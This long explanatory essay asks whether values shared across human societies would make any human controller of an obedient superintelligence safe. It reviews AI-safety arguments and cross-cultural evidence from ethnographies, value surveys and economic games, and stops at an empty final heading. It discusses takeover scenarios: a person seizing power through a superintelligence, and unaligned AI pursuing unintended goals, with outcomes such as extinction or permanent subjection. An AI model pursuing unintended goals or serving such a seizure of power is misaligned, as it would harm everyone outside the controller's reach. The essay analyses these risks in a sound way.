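# Shared human values as a reason to trust any human controller of superintelligence

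## What is the argument for trusting any human controller?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every task that matters for gaining and using power. The people who build one could end up with an unaligned AI, which pursues goals they never intended. Or they could build an obedient AI (also called "intent-aligned"), which does what a particular person intends, whatever that person's values are. That person is the superintelligence's controller.

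Nobody knows who would control a superintelligence. It might be a president, the head of an AI company, or someone less prominent who saw a chance to take control. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of DARPA, the US military's research agency. If DARPA built the first superintelligence and the head of the training program decided to seize power, anyone else could do little to stop them, because whoever controls such a system can defeat any opposition.

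Some writers believe that all humans share core values such as care, fairness and reciprocity. They think even a bad person has enough of these values that a superintelligence under human control could not turn out as badly as an unaligned one.

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, makes the case using a deliberately unpromising controller. A person's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be. Habryka argues that Putin has friends, presumably people he loves, and a sense of beauty much like anyone's. Much of what dictators do comes from the need to hold on to power, which someone in command of a superintelligence would no longer have. Habryka's best guess, which other writers dispute, is that the vast majority of humans, including bad ones, would end up wanting a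 world full of flourishing beings. Habryka is comparing that outcome with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values.

Another version of the argument requires even less goodwill from the controller. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...* is a 2026 debate between Seth Herd and a writer who goes by cousin_it about AI that answers to a single person or a small group. In the discussion under it, Herd argues that the controller only has to care about other people's wellbeing even slightly more than they want those people to suffer. Such a controller only has to tell the AI to make life better for everyone, and gives up almost nothing because the AI does the work.

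### Where the idea comes from

The claim that human minds are much alike entered AI safety as a warning about machines. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, derives it from genetics. A complex adaptation, such as a wing or the wiring behind an emotion, needs many genes working together. Suppose one has six interdependent parts, and a tenth of the population carries the gene for each. The chance that an individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Natural selection can do little to favor an adaptation that almost nobody has in full. So a gene has to become nearly universal before other genes that depend on it bring much advantage, and by the time an adaptation is complex, every member of the species has some version of it. Yudkowsky allows for differences between the sexes and for single mutations that knock out a whole adaptation, but he considers other variation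 minor, as when two birds both have wings but one has slightly smoother feathers.

Yudkowsky cites as evidence the work of the anthropologist Donald Brown, whose book *Human Universals* appeared in 1991. Brown was initially sceptical of universals. In a retrospective on the book, *Human Universals (1991)*, Brown (2017) recalls losing a bet against a colleague who believed in universal sex differences in sexual behaviour. Most American anthropologists at the time denied or played down universals of any kind. The book's best-known chapter is an ethnography of an imaginary "Universal People" who have all the traits that every known people has. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, Brown (2004) defines universals as features of culture, society, language, behaviour and mind found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, so far as anyone has examined the record. That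 qualification matters because, as Brown concedes, the sampling behind most such claims has not been rigorous.

The 2002 version of Brown's list of human universals, which the psychologist Steven Pinker printed in *The Blank Slate*, includes empathy, fairness, reciprocal exchange, admiration for generosity and a ban on murder. It also includes revenge, bias in favour of one's own group, and dominance and submission. Another entry is "moral sentiments, limited effective range of". Anyone who cites the list as evidence that a future controller would be kind has to account for these entries too.

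This similarity among humans need not extend to AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictures a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, fairly tight cluster. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people judge difference by comparison with other people. In the wider space their minds are close together, while an artificial mind could be almost anywhere. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

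Picking a controller from the human cluster therefore looks safer than picking one from the whole space of minds, but nearness in that space is a weak guide to conduct. A reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research in the field, lists things one can confidently predict about a random human, such as happiness, sadness and anger, the standard senses, and a language, but its examples don't include decency towards strangers. Two people can share the same machinery of empathy and differ greatly in how strongly it moves them. In Yudkowsky's terms that would be a difference of feathers, but it could still determine whether a controller feeds a population or starves it.

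A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected to the genetic argument, pointing out that a gene can spread even if only a fifth of the population carries the gene it depends on. Selection then acts on it at a fifth of the strength, which may be enough. The commenter added that some variants do well when rare and badly when common, so they neither take over nor die out. If a disposition to exploit other people works like that, a minority with unusual motives would persist.

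### The same argument for enhanced humans

A similar argument appears in proposals to raise human intelligence, for example by selecting or editing embryos, so that smarter people can work out how to make AI safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not. They argue that the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and that modestly enhanced people would keep the same brain architecture and emotions. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues similarly from the intuition that giving humans more power to understand and change the world is nearly always good, because they use it to help themselves, their loved ones and their societies.

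Both depend on conditions that a lone controller would not meet. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trust problems to be manageable if the enhanced people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work inside a well-designed institution. They also call worry about a power grab "entirely reasonable". tsvibt's argument depends largely on wide access to the technology. Moral majorities normally restrain people who deviate, but a technology that empowers only a few could let a deviant minority escape that restraint, or turn the few who have it into a deviant minority. Nobody would be able to restrain a lone controller of a superintelligence.

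Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, rejects the premise. He argues that humans are known to have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status, that some scheme and betray with great skill, and that wealth and power tend to corrupt even those who began with decent values. He also thinks the abstract morals people most want an AI to have are mainly cultural, passed on through language and teaching, and that most people would not arrive at them unaided. If so, a shared brain design guarantees less than the genetic argument suggests, and a controller's upbringing and surroundings matter more.

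### Six premises

Neither Habryka nor Herd offers a proof that every human would do well. Both argue about what is likely. To get from shared values to the stronger conclusion, that any human at all would be safe enough, six things have to be true:

1. All societies share a common core of moral values, such as care, fairness and reciprocity.
2. These values cover everyone the controller has power over, including foreigners and enemies, and any animals or digital minds whose interests matter.
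3. Other values that humans share, such as loyalty to the group or the desire for revenge, do not override them.
4. They guide conduct even when nothing enforces them.
5. The particular person who gains control holds them.
6. They last under abundance and long reflection.

Shared human values can guarantee that a controller will treat people well only if those values extend to everyone, outweigh other motives, and hold without outside pressure. Someone may be tender with their own family and regard a neighbouring people as vermin, because their values are real but don't extend to that people. Someone else may feel for the neighbours and still kill them out of duty or revenge. A merchant who deals honestly in a small town, where cheats lose their customers, may not know how he would behave if he could cheat without consequences.

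Supporters of the argument can try to use one premise to make up for weaknesses in the others. Herd (2026) does this with the last premise in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the longer companion to the debate with cousin_it. Herd argues that people behave better when they are safe, and that over time they become better people. A controller beyond all threat, with an honest and extremely capable adviser, would have centuries to improve. On this view, narrow sympathies at the start matter less, as long as the controller has some sympathy that can grow. The argument doesn't apply to a person who starts with none. Herd also expects secure power to make a person's values more coherent, which would be very bad if those values add up to something cruel.

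### Societies and persons, averages and bounds

A value can be present in every society without being held by every person. Brown illustrates the distinction with music and dance, which occur in all societies although not every individual dances or makes music. Some universals do apply to individuals. Everyone past infancy uses gestures and understands notions such as "not" and "and". Moral rules, however, are often universal among societies rather than individuals. Brown's list has "rape" as one entry and "rape proscribed" as the next, so every known society has the prohibition and also has people who break it. Similarly, a survey that found a norm of fairness in a thousand cultures would not show whether a given head of state cares about fairness. A superintelligence with a single controller would carry out that person's wishes, whatever the norms of their society.

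A second mistake is to draw conclusions about the worst controller from the average one. Herd gives a 90 to 99 percent chance of good to very good results if one powerful person gains control of a superintelligence, and a 1 to 10 percent chance of something truly horrible. If an empty universe counts as zero and a good future as one, a 1 percent risk brings the expected value down to zero only if the horrible outcome is 99 times as bad as the good one is good. At a 10 percent risk, nine times as bad is enough. So the average may well be positive, depending on how bad the worst cases are. But a bound on the worst outcomes must guarantee that nothing below some level will happen under any controller, and that guarantee fails even if the risk is only 1 percent.

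The difference matters more because the world may get only one controller of a superintelligence, with no chance to replace a bad one. In the debate's comment thread, Herd grants that a "bad draw" is possible. He says people who are plainly sadistic towards most other beings are probably fewer than one in a hundred but are overrepresented among the powerful. Even if he is right about most people, he does not regard obedient AI as a safe bet.

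### The outcomes to rule out

A bound needs a level, and four kinds of outcome are bad enough to set it.

Extinction is the clearest example. It is the standard fear about unaligned AI, but a human controller could choose it too. One of the strange wishes Herd lists for a controller is an empty universe, for the sake of solitude.

Vast and lasting suffering could be worse than extinction, since it might involve far more beings than have ever lived and last as long as the universe can support them. A sadist might cause it on purpose. Herd also describes a basically good person who makes a huge moral mistake, such as failing to see that digital minds can suffer, and never corrects it.

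Permanent subjection means that everyone else lives under one person's rule with no prospect of ending it. Unlike earlier rulers, a controller with a superintelligence would not need subjects' labour or have to fear revolt, and might not die of old age. The subjects could be rich and comfortable, but their ruler might also have engineered their admiration or stopped all further cultural and moral change.

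Shared decency gives the least protection against losing most of the good that was possible, because a controller could cause that loss without wishing anyone harm. Herd imagines Earth held in conservative stasis with the rest of the universe left empty. As tsvibt puts it, human values "point at narrow targets": most ways of arranging matter are neutral, and only a small fraction are very good. A controller who is kind to everyone within reach could still miss those very good arrangements through lack of interest.

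## Which moral values do all societies share?

Donald Brown published his list of human universals without data. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse treat its entries as hypotheses that still need evidence (*Is It Good to Cooperate?*, 2019). To provide some, they searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for seven moral rules and found no society that rejected any of them.

### Seven solutions to problems of cooperation

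Curry and colleagues think of morality as a collection of instincts, customs and institutions that help people cooperate. They take the problems of cooperation from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a zero-sum game, one side can gain only what the other loses, but in a non-zero-sum game both can gain, though they may first need a way to coordinate, share or hold back. Their theory, "morality-as-cooperation", predicts that people everywhere will regard the behaviour that solves each of these problems as morally good.

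Duties to family come from kin selection. A gene that makes its carriers help their relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the helper and the relative are related (one half for full siblings), *b* is what the relative gains and *c* is what the helper loses. For full siblings, this means the relative must gain more than twice what the helper loses.

Reciprocity solves a cooperation problem that can arise even between unrelated people. Suppose each of two farmers can save the other three days of harvesting by helping for one day. If both help, each saves two days overall. But whatever one farmer does, the other saves a day by staying at home, so in a single season neither has a selfish reason to help. If they expect to be neighbours for years, each can help only as long as the other does, and a farmer who cheats then loses future help worth more than the day he saved.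 Curry and colleagues derive trust, gratitude and making amends from this problem, as well as revenge, which is reciprocity for injuries.

Loyalty helps members of a group coordinate. The other four rules settle conflicts over food, land or mates with less harm than fighting to the end. Rivals can display their strength and let the weaker one give way, so both bravery and deference to superiors become virtues. They can also divide what they are competing for, which gives rise to fairness, or leave it with whoever had it first, which gives rise to respect for property.

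Curry and colleagues explain that one solution to a bargaining problem is to divide the prize in proportion to each side's bargaining power, which produces equal shares only between equals. Nobody else would have any bargaining power against the controller of a superintelligence, so a fair division by this standard would leave them nothing. The controller wouldn't necessarily take everything, though, because on this theory people follow strategies that evolution and culture have given them, and don't work out each time whether cooperation benefits them. A controller might still feel grateful or want to be fair with nothing to gain from it.

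### What ethnographers recorded

The 60 societies are a stratified random sample from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They come from six regions of the world, which makes them more independent as cases, since neighbouring societies copy each other's customs. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

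Curry and Mullins read 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms, from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009, and marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant, and the three resolved their differences by discussion. Of the final 962 moral judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk treat respect for property as good.

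The coding rules explain some of this near-unanimity. A bare mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" was enough to count as approval. Part of the search also used headings such as "Mutual Aid", which are more likely to turn up praise for cooperation than scorn. The coders also had no category for indifference. Curry and colleagues reply that they would certainly have noticed a case of explicit indifference, and that they saw none.

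Five years later, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to the rest of the archive. They compiled a dictionary of words for each rule, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "fealty" for deference, and for the matching vices. A program then counted how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. The table gives the share of societies in which each method detected each rule.

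| Rule | Hand coding, 60 societies | Dictionary, same 60 | Dictionary, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect property | 90% | 85% | 76% |
| Help your family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Help your group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Return favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Defer to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Be brave | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |

The dictionary overcounts, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. In the paragraphs that people had already coded, it flagged 579 as about family duty, and only 110 of those were correct. For bravery, the two methods also measured slightly different things, because the dictionary included words for generosity. Counting words also cannot show whether a writer is reporting praise or blame, so "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score.

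Alfano and colleagues argue that the comparison is still informative. Because the frequency of moral words differed very little between the original 60 societies and the 196 new ones, they infer that the dictionary overcounts by about the same amount in both. If so, the rules are roughly as common in the new societies as in the original 60. That supports the claim that the rules are widespread, but it adds little to the claim that no society rejects them, which still depends on the hand coding.

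### How strong is the evidence for fairness?

Fairness matters a great deal to the case for trusting a controller, but it has the weakest support of the seven rules. The coders found it in nine societies, compared with 54 for respect for property, so exceptions are easier to miss. If one society in ten rejected a rule, a random sample of nine would miss every exception about 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹), while a sample of 54 would do so only 0.3 percent of the time.

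Curry and colleagues think fairness is more common than their count suggests. Ethnographers recorded moral values only when they came up, and the researchers found more of the seven rules in societies with more text about them. The correlation was 0.43, which would account for about 18 percent of the variation between societies. The researchers also defined fairness narrowly, as dividing something in order to settle or prevent a dispute. The paragraphs contained plenty of praise for sharing and generosity and contempt for stinginess. The third coder at first counted many of these passages as fairness, which is why agreement on that rule was poor. The coders scored 0.14 for fairness and 0.75 for property, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

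The study left out general praise for sharing because it was often unclear whether the sharing was supposed to benefit relatives, friends, members of the group or people in general. This made the praise hard to classify as a type of cooperation. The distinction also matters a great deal to people outside a controller's circle, who might not benefit if the controller values sharing only with relatives and friends.

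People who agree that fairness is good can also disagree about what is fair. In a published comment on Curry and colleagues, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more work thought a three-to-one split of the earnings was fairer, while the other thought an equal split was. Curry and colleagues accept the point and say their theory predicts it, since people prefer whichever form of cooperation benefits them most. A controller who felt responsible for creating the superintelligence could sincerely believe in fairness and still conclude that they deserved nearly everything it produced.

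### Which rule wins, and whom it covers

In *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2019 results, Curry said, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." In the paper, Curry and colleagues more cautiously call the rules "plausible candidates" for universals. They could record only whether a rule was present, not how strongly people held it or what they did when two rules conflicted.

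They had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others did the reverse. In some, the duty of revenge was overwhelming, while in others it gave way to keeping the peace. Earlier surveys that they cite found that people considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38 of those. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, reach a similar view from a review of the psychology. They accept that several kinds of moral concern may be universal, but argue that history, religion, kinship and markets lead each society to stress some more than others.

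The philosopher David Wong, another of the commentators, doubts that there is always one correct way to settle such conflicts. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family and justice, so a list of their values would not show what either would advise the son to do.

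The rules can also apply only within the group. The instructions for coding respect for property described it as not stealing, "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues found several peoples who admired theft from outsiders. One ethnographer wrote that among the Bedouin, taking an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, families thought it was a good joke when their boys stole vegetables from another village, and saw it as proof of the boys' courage. Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as conflicts between two moral rules, in which admiration for bravery outweighed respect for property. That may explain why people admired the thieves, but the rule still did not protect the victims' property.

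Some societies also counted people as property. Curry and colleagues mention that societies varied in who could own what, and their examples of things owned include "each other". If an ethnographer recorded respect for property in a slave-owning society, the coders would therefore count that society as sharing the rule.

Care for anyone who is suffering is not among the seven rules. Curry and colleagues consider "care" too general a term, because a mother's love and a trader's goodwill have different origins. The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that hurting people may be the most basic moral wrong. He writes that if you punch someone in the face anywhere in the world, you will have a lot to answer for. Curry and colleagues reply that people judge harm by its effect on cooperation, so they condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard some harm in contests between groups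 as morally neutral. If they are right, the common core includes no general rule against hurting people, only a rule against hurting those one has reason to cooperate with. The question is still open within their own research programme. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* lists sympathy among the values the theory has yet to explain, along with honesty, purity and liberty.

Alfano and colleagues point out that the archive also cannot separate the views of rich and poor, old and young, or majorities and minorities within a society. It consists mostly of outsiders' descriptions, in English, of what people believe. If an ethnographer talked mainly to chiefs, the description might overstate how much the society values deference.

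### What people say they value

Questionnaires let people report their own values instead of relying on an ethnographer's account. The most widely used theory behind these questionnaires is by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values, each defined by the goal it expresses. The European Social Survey (2023), which measures these values across Europe, describes the ten as a "probably comprehensive" list of the main value orientations that different cultures recognize.

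Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible goals next to each other and conflicting goals on opposite sides. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) is next to benevolence (concern for the people one is close to). Opposite them are power (status and control over people and resources) and achievement. Tradition, conformity and security form another group, opposite self-direction and stimulation. Hedonism lies between stimulation and achievement. The arrangement can be tested, because it implies that people who give unusual weight to one value should tend to give less to those across the circle.

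In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared average ratings of values from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations with those from schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. The values ranked in much the same order everywhere. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism were most important; security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle; and power, tradition and stimulation were last.

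This supports the argument more strongly than anything in the ethnographies. People in very different countries say they care more about others' welfare than about power, and universalism explicitly includes strangers. The ranking also holds up against a common survey problem, that some people give everything a high score, because they still have to rate some values above others.

But the ranking describes national averages, so a nation can rank power near the bottom even if a few of its citizens want it more than anything else. The circle also implies that people who prize power should tend to care less than others about universalism and benevolence, which is a reason to worry about those few. The ratings are also self-reported, so they may partly reflect what is respectable to say, since few people like to describe themselves as wanting to dominate others.

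### Moral foundations

Schwartz's survey covers values of all kinds, including pleasure and excitement. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, deals specifically with moral judgment. It holds that a few basic moral intuitions are available to people everywhere, and that each culture builds its own morality from them. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity).

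Sanctity is probably the moral foundation least familiar to secular readers. Brahmins in one Indian study thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke rules about pollution by death. Moral foundations theory treats care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Its founders require a foundation to be common across cultures, but it need not be strictly universal.

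In many countries, answers to their first questionnaire did not sort cleanly into five groups, and the questions about care and fairness were especially unreliable outside rich Western countries. Critics complained that "fairness" combined two separate ideas. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) wrote a new questionnaire to address both problems. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.) They replaced fairness with equality, meaning equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, meaning rewards that match contributions. They began with 116 statements, tested them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and eventually kept 36.

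The main test used about 200 people in each of 19 other countries, 3,902 in all. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well statements such as "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain" described them. Average scores for care ranged from 3.03 in Japan to 4.38 in Egypt, above the midpoint of the scale in every country. The six-part structure fitted the answers across all 19 countries.

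Equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated (0.21 on average), so valuing equality doesn't reliably predict whether someone thinks people should get what they earn. Proportionality also scored higher than equality in all 19 countries. This is partly because several of the equality statements call for everyone to have the same income, a more radical idea than paying hard workers more. Still, anyone who expects a controller's sense of fairness to produce equal shares is relying on the less popular idea of fairness.

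### Do the answers mean the same thing everywhere?

Researchers can compare two countries' scores only if people in both interpret the questions and use the scale in the same way. Atari and colleagues tested this statistically by checking whether people with the same underlying level of a moral concern would give the same answers in different countries. They accepted a foundation as comparable if no more than 25 percent of the relevant measurements differed between countries. Care passed easily, at about 5 percent, and loyalty passed narrowly, at 24.6 percent. Sanctity failed, at 39.5 percent, so they advise caution about comparing countries on it. One troublesome statement was that the human body should be treated like a temple.

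Earlier evidence on whether the theory applies across cultures is mixed. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) tested a short version of the original questionnaire in 30 societies and concluded that its five-part structure held up. Atari and colleagues object that sorting societies only into WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups hides the differences within each group. They also cite a study of 27 countries in which the short questionnaire did not meet the standard for comparing scores.

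Even the new scores show signs that people use rating scales differently. Egypt had the highest average on five of the six foundations, and Japan had the lowest on five. Egyptians may be more morally concerned about nearly everything, or they may be more willing to choose a 5. For Schwartz's values, the standard correction, which the German social science institute GESIS recommends, is to subtract each person's average rating from their rating of each value. This leaves a measure of each value's relative importance to that person.

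Applying a rough version of this correction to the national averages removes the gap in care. Japan's score for care is 0.30 above its average for all six foundations, and Egypt's is 0.20 above. The correction would also erase a real difference if one population valued morality more as a whole. But care scores above the national average for the six foundations in all 19 countries, so its importance doesn't depend on how readily people give high ratings.

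Two other problems are harder to correct. The care statements refer to "people" or "another human being" and leave participants to imagine who that is, so someone may agree strongly while thinking of a neighbour, without having considered an enemy. The samples also included only people educated enough to complete surveys online, as Atari acknowledges in *Decoding morality across cultures*, an interview with Kara-Yakoubian (2024).

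A questionnaire can also miss values that its designers never thought to ask about. To address this problem, *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* tries to derive moral categories from traditional societies' own lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment. If current theories omit important concerns, societies could share more values than those theories suggest, and the missing values may not be benign.

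### Loyalty, courage and obedience

The evidence that all societies value fairness is also evidence that they value loyalty to the group, bravery and deference to superiors. In the hand-coded ethnographies, all three appear more often than fairness does. The coders found loyalty in 44 societies, bravery in 32 and deference in 35. Their examples of loyalty included going to war for one's group, and their examples of deference included obeying those higher in a hierarchy.

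A supporter of the argument could perhaps rely on care and set these other values aside in the United States, where people's answers about care and fairness are largely separate from their answers about loyalty, authority and sanctity. But Atari and colleagues found the same division in only two of their 19 countries, Ireland and New Zealand. In 16 countries all six foundations formed a single cluster, meaning that people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others too. Some of that clustering may again come from people who give high ratings to everything.

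Authority had the strongest overall links to the other foundations in 14 of the 19 countries, loyalty in three, equality in Belgium, proportionality in Morocco, and care in none. These links measure how closely a concern is connected with the rest of a population's moral outlook, not how much people value it, and care scored higher than authority in most of the countries. Schwartz and Bardi found that people ranked tradition near the bottom and conformity in the middle, which also suggests a smaller role for obedience.

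Not every society admires all three of these values. An ethnographer of the !Kung San, a hunting and gathering people of southern Africa, reported that they attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Alfano and colleagues list the !Kung San as an apparent counter-example to the rule about bravery. But deference is widespread enough to affect what a controller could do, because many of the controller's subjects would think it right to obey a superior. A controller with the same values might sincerely believe that they owed this obedience.

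## Do people in different societies act on these values alike?

Ethnographies and questionnaires record what people say is right. To see what people do when fairness costs them something, economists and anthropologists have them play games for real money. The best known is the ultimatum game.

### Dividing money with a stranger

Two players play the ultimatum game once, without knowing who the other is. The experimenter puts up a sum, say $100, and the first player offers part of it to the second. If the second player accepts an offer of $30, the first keeps the other $70. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

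Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, because even $1 is better than nothing. A first player who cared only about money, and expected the same of the other player, would therefore offer $1. University students rarely play this way. They usually offer half, and their offers average 40 to 45 percent. They refuse an offer of 20 percent about half the time, giving up $20 to stop the other player from getting $80.

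This could be human nature, or only the habit of students in market economies. To find out, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, for stakes worth at least a day's wages (*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, 2005). First players did not commonly offer the minimum in any of these societies. But average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru, to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. When Henrich used the Machiguenga procedure with students in Los Angeles, they offered 48 percent on average.

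Second players differed just as much in which offers they refused. The Tsimane of Bolivia refused none of 70 offers, though nearly half were for 30 percent or less. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 43 percent of offers of 20 percent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half.

Henrich and colleagues think people often played the game as if it were a familiar situation from daily life. When a Lamalera crew brings in a large catch, someone carefully divides it into fixed shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. The Hadza also share meat, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. Among the Au and Gnau, anyone who accepts a large gift owes the giver and has lower status until they repay the debt, which may mean giving political support.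 That would explain why Au and Gnau players turned down generous offers.

A controller who made everyone rich might expect nothing in return, or might think that everyone now owed them obedience. A controller who divided wealth as the Machiguenga did in the ultimatum game might consider 15 percent, one of their most common offers, a reasonable amount to give a stranger. Most Machiguenga who received low offers seem to have found them acceptable, since they refused only one.

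People can also make generous offers because they fear refusal. Where the pattern of refusals allowed it, Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned first players the most. Average offers were higher, but self-interested people might still have made them if they overestimated the risk of refusal. Nobody could refuse a controller's offer, so this fear would not make a controller generous.

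### Markets, religion and punishment

Two features of a society explained 47 percent of the differences in average offers. One was how much people depended on cooperation with non-relatives to make a living. The other was a combined measure of the society's size, its political complexity, and how much its people used markets.

A second round of experiments also found the link with markets. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, measured the share of calories that households bought, which ranged from none among the Hadza to all in Missouri. Participants played the ultimatum game and two others, including one in which the second player cannot refuse the offer. Offers were 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher for every 20-percentage-point increase in the share of calories a community bought, even after the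 researchers accounted for income, wealth, education and age.

Christians and Muslims offered about 6 to 10 percentage points more than other participants in two of the three games. Only about a tenth of participants belonged to neither religion, and most of them lived in a few places. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent, so they call their conclusion about religion "quite tentative".

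The link with markets is also only a correlation, which could arise if fair-minded people move to places with more trade. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a 2013 review, cites evidence against this explanation from 57 communities in Ethiopia. Customary rights tie people there to their land, so migration is unlikely to explain why those more involved in markets treat strangers more fairly.

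Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues conclude that fairness towards strangers comes partly from norms and institutions that developed over history, not only from evolved psychology. This conclusion fits Millidge's view that much of morality is cultural, and it weakens the genetic argument for trusting any human controller.

Societies also differ in how willing people are to punish unfairness. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) found that people in all 15 populations they studied were more likely to refuse an ultimatum offer the further it fell below half. But in five populations fewer than 15 percent refused an offer of one tenth, while in four others more than 60 percent did. The researchers also let a third player, who had lost nothing, pay a tenth of a day's wage to fine a player who had given another nothing. About 28 percent of the Tsimane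 and the Hadza chose to pay, compared with over 90 percent of the Gusii and the Maragoli in Kenya.

### Punishing generosity

People can also punish those who behave well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) compared 1,120 students in 16 cities using a public goods game. Four anonymous players each start with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who contributed nothing.

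If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the other three earn 24 each. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but if everyone does that, each earns only 20.

The students played ten rounds of this game without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could anonymously spend one token to take three away from anyone they chose.

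Students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did, about as harshly in one city as in another. But some students also paid to punish people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was lightest in Boston and heaviest in Muscat, and in some cities students punished generous players as harshly as freeloaders. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

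| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Boston and Muscat contributed about the same amount. The chance to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston and made no difference in Muscat. Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where students punished generous contributors more (a rank correlation of −0.90).

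Revenge probably explains part of this. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished generous players more in the next, perhaps because they guessed those players had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that other students may have resented do-gooders for making them look bad, or enjoyed dominating people.

Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law is weaker and where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. The economist Herbert Gintis also linked it to a lack of democracy. But National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China scores poorly on measures of democracy and still has relatively little antisocial punishment.

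Reciprocity includes revenge, so a controller who took criticism as an injury might punish the people trying hardest to help, and feel justified.

People also disagree about how to respond to someone who has clearly done wrong. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* (Eriksson, Simpson and Vartanova, 2021) draws on a study of more than 22,000 people in 57 societies. Participants watched an animation in which four triangles take turns collecting circles from a common pool, until one takes all the remaining circles. They then rated possible responses to the culprit. People in richer societies approved more of gossip about the culprit and less of physical confrontation.

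Eriksson and colleagues also looked at which qualities people in each society most want children to learn. Societies that emphasized tolerance and respect for others tended to be more cooperative, while an emphasis on unselfishness was a weaker predictor of cooperation. These two emphases vary fairly independently between societies. If the same is true of tolerance and unselfishness in individuals, an unselfish controller might still not tolerate people living in ways the controller disliked.

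### Intentions and guilt

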